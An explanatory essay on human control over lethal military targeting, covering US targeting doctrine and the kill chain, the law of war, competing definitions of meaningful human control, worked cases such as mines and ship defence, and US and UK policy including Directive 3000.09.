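# Human control over lethal targeting decisions: definitions, failures and the effect of policy changes

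## How a strike is decided and where people take part

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what or whom to attack and by what means, carry out the attack and check the result. Intelligence analysts, sensor operators, planners, lawyers, commanders and weapon crews all take part, and they do a growing share of the work with software. Many governments say that, whatever the software does, a person decides when to use lethal force. In practice, a strike results from a series of smaller decisions, often made by people who never meet, and a promise of human control can refer to any of them.

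Military and civilian decision-makers have long used computers. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems (software that processes data to help people decide) back to the 1970s. The early ones relied on hand-written decision trees; developers now train many of them on data instead. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), international talks on military AI focused for most of a decade on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. It was only from 2023 that the talks widened to include software that helps people with targeting, planning and intelligence.

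### Planned strikes and strikes at short notice

US forces publish their targeting procedure in some detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into two categories. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, and dynamic targeting covers those that appear or change too late for the plan. The difference is timing, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) warns against equating "deliberate" with fixed targets and "dynamic" with mobile ones. A building can fall into either category, since staff may watch one for weeks and treat it as a target only when a particular person enters.

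In an invented example, an informant describes a two-storey house at the edge of a town as an enemy command post. If nothing is urgent, the house goes through the planned targeting process. A unit or an analyst nominates it, which means proposing a strike on it. Staff then compile an electronic folder of evidence on what the building does, how much it matters and where a weapon should hit. Once the folder meets a set standard, staff add the house to a list of candidate targets.

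The commander may then ask the wider intelligence community to vet the target, which means checking that its description is right. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and intend it for targets at high risk of being mischaracterised or of having both civilian and military uses. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the answer is unfavourable. A validation board then checks whether striking the house would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the house passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on striking it. Subordinate commands choose targets from those lists for a given period, staff rank them, and the joint force commander approves the ranking. For air strikes, the preparation usually takes 72 to 96 hours and ends in an order covering 24 hours. About five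 such orders are at different stages at any one time.

Strikes at short notice leave only minutes for the same questions. The doctrine requires the same general diligence but accepts a less detailed picture of the target. The US Air Force acknowledges that this means less coordination, less thought about fuse settings and the direction of attack, and sometimes a less suitable munition, which raises the risk of collateral damage. In 2026, a contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-discussion site, imagined an extreme case. A partner country's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty to advise. Analysts whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the picture of the target's habits. In this fictional scenario, most of the human work comes before the moment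 of approval, and the person approving can inspect very little of it.

### The house, step by step

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The steps can overlap, and one armed drone can sometimes be used for all six.

In the find step, staff start from the commander's priorities and a plan for where to point sensors. A radio intercept comes in from the edge of the town, the informant's report seems to match it, and an analyst, or a program that sifts intercepts, marks the house. Staff then decide whether to pursue it at once, hand it to the planners, keep looking, drop it, or enter it on the no-strike list, which holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. The most likely error at this step is a wrong inference. The US Air Force acknowledges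 that observers mostly cannot see a target's function directly, and that working it out can involve "speculation". In this case the staff have only the intercept and the informant's report. Nobody has seen a command post, and the transmitter may be in the house next door.

The fix step should turn this suspicion into an identification and a position. Operators point a drone's camera and other sensors at the house, and analysts combine the data. They need coordinates accurate enough for a weapon, an estimate of how long the opportunity will last, and positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the intended target is a lawful military one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe positive identification by its methods, which include visual recognition, electronic signatures, friend-or-foe equipment and other physical measurements. Those methods suit a tank or an aircraft, which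 can be recognized by its shape or emissions, but a house used as a command post looks like any other house. A sharp picture can confirm that the crew has found the building the informant meant without adding any evidence about what goes on inside. An old database entry can likewise give accurate coordinates for a building that has since changed hands.

Tracking keeps the target under observation until the strike has had its effect. Since the house will not move, staff watch who goes in, who comes out and when. Sensors are scarce, and if a commander diverts the drone for forty minutes, the record has a gap. The doctrine expects staff who lose track of a target to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step. The danger in tracking a car is that the camera picks up a different one, while a camera watching the house can miss a family that enters by a door outside its view.

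The decision to strike is made in the step that doctrine calls "target". Staff validate the house, check it against the no-strike and restricted lists, choose a weapon, keep friendly aircraft out of the way, estimate the harm to civilians and ask for approval. This can take longer than any other step. Much of it depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when, against whom and on whose authority forces may use force. These rules combine law with national policy and the needs of the mission, so they can forbid a strike that the law would permit. For the house, they might require two independent sources, or a general's signature if staff expect civilians to die.

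The collateral damage estimate is a forecast, made before a strike, of harm to civilians and civilian property. Trained and certified staff normally produce it, and the commander decides whether to accept the risk. A correct calculation can still give a wrong estimate if the information behind it is wrong. If the staff believe that a house holds six fighters and nobody else, the estimate will be low even if the house is full of children. The estimate also assumes that the target was identified correctly, so a mistake made in the find step can go undetected.

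Who approves a strike depends on how authority is delegated. The joint force commander may keep the authority to strike urgent targets or pass it to the air component commander, who may pass it on to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division. Some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. The people who approve strikes can therefore differ greatly in rank and in the time and information they have.

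In the engage step, the order goes to the crew, who have to receive it, understand it and confirm that the target is hostile. They also watch for changes and can break off the attack if, for example, a bus stops outside the house. They are usually poorly placed to reassess whether the house is a command post, because analysts elsewhere have the evidence. The strike can still go wrong at this step because of a wrong digit in the coordinates, a fault in the weapon or someone who walks in after release.

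Staff assessing a strike first check whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did. A direct hit on the wrong house passes that check. To learn that the dead were a family, staff need other evidence, from survivors, hospitals or people on the ground, and the camera that guided the strike may supply none of it. If they record the house as a destroyed command post, the mistake becomes part of the intelligence for the next search.

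### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomy describe a person's place in this sequence as in, on or out of a loop of decisions. Suppose an armed drone circles the town with software that recognises the type of radio the enemy's command posts use. With a human in the loop, the drone marks the house, sends a picture and cannot strike until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the drone can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. It might signal that it will fire in twenty seconds unless the person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the house as a target and nobody can call the drone back. The last human decision was to send it to that area with that description of a target.

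US policy uses different terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that in-the-loop roughly matches the official category of semi-autonomous weapons, and that on-the-loop comes closest to operator-supervised ones. The article also gives an example showing that hardware alone does little to determine the category. The arms company Anduril marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. The US Patriot air-defence missile system allows both arrangements. In manual mode the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it without the operator. Switching from one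 arrangement to the other takes only a setting or an order.

The three terms describe only a person's position in the decision. Someone in the loop may have a day to review a full folder, or ninety seconds to review a number on a screen. People disagree about how much more a person needs before the control counts as meaningful.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people to consider, but does not release a weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes how such systems can flag relevant information, forecast events such as troop movements, and recommend actions, including which targets to strike. A single system may do one or more of these. Militaries can use these systems when building target lists, during a strike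 and when assessing it afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon operates only during the strike.

Within this broad category, Wood and colleagues distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, and argue that a criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another. Their example of intelligence processing is MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir. It merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors and social media, applies models that detect and track vehicles and structures, and, according to the company, alerts users when conditions they have set are met. This processing does not put the house on a list of proposed targets, whereas a nomination system does. If processing software mislabels an aerial on the roof, analysts will have faulty evidence to weigh. Nomination software that ranks the house first also directs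 the staff's attention to it, so they may never examine a more important building ranked four hundredth.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, needs a target description, fixed in advance, that its sensors can match, so "command post" is not enough. The person who launches it approves a general rule, for example to attack any transmitter of a certain type inside a set area during the next two hours, and the weapon later applies that rule to a particular building. If an aid agency in the area uses the same type of radio, the weapon will attack the agency's office unless something interrupts it. A decision-support system with the same fault would put a wrong entry on a screen, which causes harm only if people believe it and act on it.

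According to Blanchard and Bruun, the safeguards for autonomous weapons are limits on target type, area and duration, along with some means of stopping the attack, while the safeguard that matters for decision support is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. If users cannot or do not do this, the difference between the two kinds of system shrinks. A decision-support system whose operator approves every recommendation is effectively an autonomous weapon. Engineers can also reduce the difference through design. In some experimental programmes, the software connects to real-time fire control and automatically cues the weapon for its user.

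### What the law of war asks of the attacker

The main treaty rules governing the attack on the house are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), which states adopted in 1977. The United States has signed it but not ratified it. This matters less because rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist in customary law, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes applies in wars between states and in civil wars.

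Under the duty of distinction in Article 48, attackers must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. A working command post is a military objective, while a family home is not. If attackers doubt whether a house is in military use, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is not. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the usual view that there is a single threshold at which an attacker becomes "certain enough", partly because forces do not actually select targets that way.

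Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians as such and sets the rule of proportionality. Even if the house is a command post, the attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The collateral damage estimate puts a figure on the expected harm, but no formula converts the advantage of disrupting a headquarters into a number of lives, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

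Article 57 governs precautions in attack. A speaker at a 2021 roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) divided it into seven components. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. In the fix step, they must do everything feasible to verify the target, and in the target step, they must take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. They must refrain from an attack likely to do excessive harm, cancel or suspend one that turns out to be unlawful, give warning where circumstances permit, and choose the less dangerous of two targets that offer a similar advantage. The ICRC describes the practical meaning of "feasible" as controversial and says it may depend partly on how important and urgent it is to destroy the target. The law can therefore require less checking when a target is fleeting, but it is less clear how far a force may rely on urgency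 that its own fast procedures created.

None of these articles expressly requires a human in the loop. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters in the 1970s plainly had people in mind, but it does not say that a person must approve each target just before the weapon strikes. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets people rely on automated tools to reach and carry out these judgments. They report equally wide agreement that this reliance has limits, because people must be able to foresee and control a weapon's effects and cannot hand their legal responsibility to a machine. Where those limits lie is unsettled. Under the duty to cancel, for example, it seems to count against a drone that is out of the loop that nobody can cancel its attack, but artillery shells are lawful and cannot be cancelled in flight either. The stronger objection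 is that a drone may search a town for two hours, so the assessment it acts on may be out of date when it strikes, whereas a shell lands within minutes of the gunner's assessment.

A government's pledge to keep a person in the loop can therefore go further than the text of these articles requires, but it does not guarantee compliance with them. A commander who approves the strike on the house without making feasible checks breaches Article 57 even though a person made the decision. Article 36 of the same treaty obliges states to review whether new weapons are lawful before using them. Autonomous weapons clearly fall under it, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear how far the obligation extends to software that only informs the decision.

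## What counts as meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from April 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 criticised its government's policy on unmanned weapons. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared two official statements. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval. According to the note, this would be legal as long as the system properly assessed the law-of-war principles.

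Both statements could be true, because a person always sets some part of a weapon's mission, even if only the area it searches. The group argued that setting parameters is not enough and asked for three things. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, a person must start the attack with a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

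Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over "individual attacks". One attack may cover several objects, but the group argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh attention to the target and its surroundings. Others soon used the phrase without specifying individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published in 2014 by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned that speakers could now mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks.

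By then the idea had become a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, found two views of its legal status. Some people treat it as a design principle that helps weapons comply with existing law. Others want a new legal requirement, so that a weapon able to obey every existing rule would still be illegal if people lacked meaningful control over it. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, objects to the second view on the grounds that the law already obliges attackers to gather information about a target, so including this in a new requirement adds nothing. The law does cover information, but Additional Protocol I does not expressly require a person to approve each target, and the campaign group Article 36 wanted a rule that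 made human control explicit. It argued that proportionality has no answer a machine could compute, because the rule requires a person to make a moral judgment.

### How much a person has to know

The main disagreement about information is how much a person needs. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of researchers, proposed a demanding minimum. Commanders would need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and the ability to react to any changes since planning. They would have to think actively about the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely harm, and have a way to suspend or abort it quickly.

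Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have attacked without perfect, real-time knowledge since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. If hardly any past use of force meets a standard, they argue, the standard does little to clarify what autonomy changes. At the opposite extreme, they describe a person in a room who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a bulb lights up, without knowing what the weapon is fired at or why. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, but knows enough about the missile, the possible targets and the situation to judge whether to fire.

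Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful human control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, designers build and test the weapon, and armed forces train its users, so that people can control its use effectively.

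Armed forces could apply this standard, but it is poorly suited to showing that an accepted practice lacks meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre build it from current practice and assume that control over accepted weapons is already meaningful in some sense. Their point about the rock and the comparison with artillery shells are also less persuasive for a weapon that searches for hours, because the ability to abort matters much more there.

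### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have approached the question through theories of moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to help an injured stranger outside but be unable to go, so the process behind the inaction does not respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a weapon together with the people who design and use it, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

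They call one condition tracking. The whole decision-making system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many models, programs or devices separate a person from the effects. The system must detect relevant facts, such as whether children are present at the target. It must also act on what those facts mean to the people responsible, so that the presence of children changes what the weapon does.

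Good test results do not prove tracking. The paper describes an image classifier that reliably distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Targeting software that had learned to recognise command posts by the vehicles parked outside could perform well in trials and then select a clinic with similar vehicles outside.

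The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and the possible effects of using it. The same person must also understand, or be able to understand, that others may legitimately blame them, or hold other moral attitudes towards them, because of those effects and their role. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

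The tracing condition requires one person to both understand the system and accept responsibility for what it does, so an organisation full of conscientious people can still fail it. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

Meaningful control does not make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime has meaningful control over it, and is clearly culpable for that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also explains why being present is not enough for control and why distance from the target does not by itself remove it. The account is harder to use as a test, because it leaves open whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van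 den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may disagree about whether a given weapon meets it.

### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

A commander needs limits that staff can write into an order. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, starts by requiring that the user of an autonomous weapon be reasonably certain about its effects in the specific place of use, and exercise judgment and intent in the specific attack.

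The study groups the measures that make this possible into three kinds. Some restrict the weapon, by limiting what types of target it can attack, where and for how long it operates, and what effects it has, or by making it shut down if it leaves its area or malfunctions. Others control the surroundings, for example with a fence or an exclusion zone that keeps civilians out. The rest let people supervise the weapon and intervene. At a workshop in 2019, experts applied these measures to invented scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, which suggested that no single combination would suit every situation. When one measure is unreliable, others have to be stricter. If the enemy can jam the radio link, operators cannot count on being able to intervene, so the weapon needs a narrower target description and a fail-safe.

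Supervision also takes people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for a safe ratio of humans to robots:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Here Nh is the number of people needed, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people. Fifty such drones would need 101, which suggests that a single operator watching a swarm would quickly fall below the ratio.

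The ICRC itself wants binding limits. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. For all others it proposes to:

- allow only targets that are military objectives by nature, such as warships and military radars;
- limit the area, the duration and the number of engagements;
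- confine use to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- ensure, as far as feasible, that a person can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it, and otherwise require an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation.

In the 2021 position reproduced by the ICRC (2022), the restrictions on target type and civilian presence were examples of possible limits. In the 2025 paper, new rules must include both, and the ICRC (2026) repeated this demand in March. These limits would prevent any autonomous weapon from attacking the house used as a command post, because a house becomes a military objective only through its use. However, the proposal does not cover decision-support systems, so software could still put the house on a list for people to approve.

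### Control across a military organisation

All these accounts must specify whose control counts. Merel Ekelhof addresses this question in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog that draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Her example is an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, staff have validated the target, estimated the risk to civilians as low and recommended GPS-guided bombs. The pilot flies to the right area and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer suggests the best moment. The pilot typically never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

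This is a routine mission with a crewed aircraft, yet the pilot's role uncomfortably resembles pressing a button when a bulb lights up. Ekelhof concludes that whether the operator has meaningful control may be the wrong question, because control is distributed among the people who set objectives, develop and approve targets, estimate harm and choose weapons. She would instead ask how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over critical targeting decisions.

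Her example shows that ordinary bombing would fail a test applied only to the operator, and that such a test would miss most of the places where mistakes arise. But somebody in her example did choose the compound, whereas nobody chooses the particular object in advance when a weapon searches an area and strikes whatever matches its target description. Boulanin and colleagues accept that control is spread along the chain of command, but insist that earlier human involvement cannot replace measures at the point of use that let people judge the specific attack. Distributed control is therefore a valid defence of the F-16 mission but not, by itself, of sending out a weapon to find its own targets.

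### Five conditions

Together these accounts support five conditions that an investigator could check after a strike:

- Knowledge: someone who took part in the decision could say what the target was, why it was lawful to attack, how the weapon would recognise it and what else nearby might match.
- Time: that person had long enough to examine the evidence before the weapon was beyond recall.
- Authority to refuse: the person could reject the target, or decline to launch, without first needing someone else's permission.
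- Ability to stop: someone could halt the attack if circumstances changed, or limits on area and duration left little room for change.
- Traceable responsibility: records identify a person who understood the weapon and knew that they would answer for its effects.

Every account includes knowledge in some form. ICRAC calls for time to deliberate, and both ICRAC and the ICRC call for a way to stop an attack. The last condition restates tracing. No account lists authority to refuse separately, but Horowitz and Scharre's "conscious decisions" presuppose it, since a person who is only allowed to approve an attack is not making a decision.

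Different people can meet different conditions, as they must in Ekelhof's example. The pilot can rely on an analyst's knowledge of the compound if the analyst actually examined it and the pilot has good reason to trust the process. All five conditions apply to a specific attack, so a general does not meet them by approving the rules of engagement months earlier.

### A ship's automatic missile defence

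At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision, according to Horowitz and Scharre. On a warship under attack, the crew may have no time to approve each shot. They control the system by setting its rules, deciding when to switch it on, and watching it so they can switch it off.

The knowledge condition is easier to meet here than in most cases. A missile flying at a ship is a military object by nature, and the crew can survey the sea and air around them before they activate the system. The captain can refuse to activate it, an operator can stop it, and both are identifiable. It is less clear that the time condition is met, because that depends on what counts as one attack. If each interception is a separate attack, nobody deliberates about it. If defending the ship against a salvo is one attack, as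 Article 36's definition seems to allow, the crew deliberates before activating the system. The second reading is more convincing as long as every object that fits the profile is a threat. That reading fails near a busy air route if the system might mistake an airliner for an attacking aircraft, because each target would then need its own judgment.

The need for speed does not always justify using a weapon that leaves no time for a person to intervene. The ICRC argues that if an attacker could feasibly use another weapon that leaves time for a person to prevent civilian harm, the duty of precaution may require that choice. A force that chooses when to attack usually has more alternatives than a ship seconds from being hit.

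### An anti-vehicle mine

An anti-vehicle mine that is set off by a passing vehicle selects its target without human intervention, and the ICRC classes it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The soldiers who lay it know the road and the explosive, but not whether a tank or a school bus will arrive first, and either would set it off. They may have had ample time and full authority to refuse the task, but their last decision could come months before the explosion, and ordinarily nobody can stop the mine in time. Responsibility can be traced only if someone recorded who ordered and laid the minefield.

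An unfenced mine on a public road therefore fails on knowledge and on the ability to stop. A minefield behind a guarded fence, with mines that deactivate after a set period, comes much closer to passing, even with the same sensor. States have long regulated mines in this way. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, and a 1996 protocol on landmines includes requirements for fencing, monitoring and limited operating life. The 1997 treaty banned mines designed for a person to trigger but left anti-vehicle mines legal, so the five conditions are stricter than the law in some places.

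### An operator who approves a machine-made list

In this case a program ranks buildings as possible targets and an operator approves or rejects each one. The operator is in the loop, and the arrangement formally meets all five conditions. In practice it can meet them better or worse than any of the other arrangements.

If the list has 120 buildings and the operator has an hour, each building gets thirty seconds. If the screen shows only an address and a score, the operator does not know why the program suggested a building, and Article 36 counted that information as essential. If superiors question every rejection but no approval, the operator has little practical authority to refuse. The records identify only the operator, who may know nothing about how the program errs and so may not meet the tracing condition. Where users merely rubber-stamp the machine's output, Boulanin and colleagues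 describe the systems as autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

The same program could leave people with more control than Ekelhof's pilot has if they had a day to review ten buildings, could see the underlying evidence and had a commander who accepted rejections. The presence of an approval button is very little evidence of control, so an investigator would need to know how long people spent on each target, what evidence the program displayed and how many targets they rejected.

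### A commander who approves an area but no individual target

A commander might authorise a weapon to attack any transmitter of a certain type inside a marked area for two hours. The philosopher Peter Asaro would not count this as meaningful human control, because he holds that a human operator must decide to initiate each individual attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda replies that a commander who properly follows a targeting procedure such as NATO's will use the weapon only where it can behave as intended, and will be responsible for using it anywhere else.

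Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require someone to act at the last moment, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. The commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law where it would be used, the chance of enemy tampering, the training of its operators and whether staff could deactivate it immediately. An official duty to consider all this does not ensure that a commander can do it.

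Whether an attack meets the five conditions depends on the area. At sea, in a closed zone containing only enemy warships, a commander may know enough about everything the weapon could strike to judge it as a single attack, particularly if the authorisation lasts twenty minutes and an operator can cancel it. In a town where an aid agency uses the same type of radio as the enemy, the commander cannot say what the weapon will hit. Each transmitter then needs a separate judgment, which nobody makes. Having enough time and authority before launch does not make up for the commander's lack of knowledge.

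### American and British wording

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has adopted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" as its standard. US Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, calls this standard ambiguous and possibly elastic. The directive specifies who must exercise judgment and over what, but it sets no minimum, so the appropriate level in a given case could be low.

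British wording has changed repeatedly. In a 2013 Commons debate (Hansard, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*), a minister repeated that weapons would always be under human control, and said that a person was always involved in setting the parameters of defensive systems with an automatic mode. Article 36 had just called that kind of involvement insufficient. The government later described meaningful human control as "an emergent concept" that it was working to define, according to Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*.

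The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the recognition that some limit was needed but said that the policy lacked detail. In one parliamentary answer, the ministry combined its phrase with the language of meaningful control, promising "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement across the system lifecycle", from development to deployment.

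"Involvement" is a weaker word than "control" or "judgment", since an engineer who tests a sensor is involved in every later strike. Spreading human involvement across a weapon's lifecycle fits Ekelhof's description of how armed forces work, but leaves open how much must remain at the point of use. The wording also affects Britain's statement that it has no fully autonomous weapons. The UK Government defined these in its UN submission as systems that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. A weapon that selects its own targets would therefore fall outside the definition whenever the government judged the human involvement appropriate and kept someone accountable. The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the machine can do after activation, which is easier for an outsider to check.

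### Two objections to the phrase

American officials object that the goal is for force to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, rather than for humans to control the machine, and that automation can help with this. A missile that corrects its own course may hit the intended tank where a manually guided one would hit the house beside it. Conversely, an operator can have complete command of a drone's flight and camera and still approve every suggested target without thinking. The term "judgment" describes what is missing in that case better than "control" does.

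An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, whose writer helped develop the concept, replies that the earliest version of meaningful human control never required physical control of an autonomous weapon. It describes control as the structures, including processes and doctrine, that people create to manage the conduct of war. This fits the original text, since none of Article 36's three elements involves physically controlling a weapon. But under this reading, the two positions differ mostly over whether there is a minimum standard. "Meaningful" implies that some arrangements are inadequate in all circumstances, while "appropriate" leaves the amount of judgment to whoever assesses the circumstances.

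The other common objection is that the phrase is too vague to enforce. Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a clear definition, it risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only shifted the argument to what "meaningful" meant. A state could sign a treaty containing the phrase and carry on as before. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, answer that the ambiguity can be constructive, because states that disagree on details can start from a shared principle and work out its content later. Their own proposals for that content begin with operator training and system design.

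The law of war already relies on open terms such as "feasible" and "excessive", so vagueness alone does not disqualify a rule. But decades of military manuals, legal argument and court judgments support the use of those terms, and "meaningful" has no such history. Conditions like the five above would narrow the gap. However precise they are, though, nobody outside the government could establish whether a particular strike met them without evidence of how long the review took, what the operator saw and whether anyone could refuse. In 2013 Article 36 noted that Britain did not publish its legal reviews of new weapons and kept its rules of engagement confidential.

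## What US Directive 3000.09 requires and what it leaves out

The main US rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09 of the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a revision in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive again, but in September *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the 2023 text.

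The directive is internal policy and binds only the department. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control. Within the department, the directive applies to lethal and non-lethal weapons at every stage from design to use in combat. Its stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

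### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, so other kinds of automation do not count. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a hypersonic missile that uses AI to improve its flight path. That use of AI does not make the missile autonomous under the directive, because the missile does not choose what to hit.

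Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that select their own targets, but operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may do almost everything else by itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and homing in. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a particular model of tank, so an operator cannot make a weapon semi-autonomous by "selecting" every tank of one model in a district.

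Just Security describes a case that this definition leaves open. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

The directive also defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend them to do. A drone that can choose targets, but that the army intends to use only against targets chosen by operators, fits both definitions. Whether it needs senior review depends on its intended use, which outsiders cannot easily check.

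### Judgment, testing and limits on an attack

The directive's best-known clause requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it sets no minimum. A separate clause requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Neither clause specifies when in an attack someone must exercise judgment.

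The rules on equipment and training are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and know which actions the system will perform and which they must perform themselves. They must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and periodically review whether training and doctrine convey its limits. These rules help people know what a weapon will do and, to some extent, stop it. But they set no minimum time for examining a target and do not protect an operator who refuses to attack one.

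The directive requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, check resistance to cyberattack and, for weapons that use AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms using new data. After a weapon enters service, any changes to it need further tests to confirm they have not weakened critical safety features, and the military service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require more testing. The directive sets no maximum error rate, although it makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing research on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

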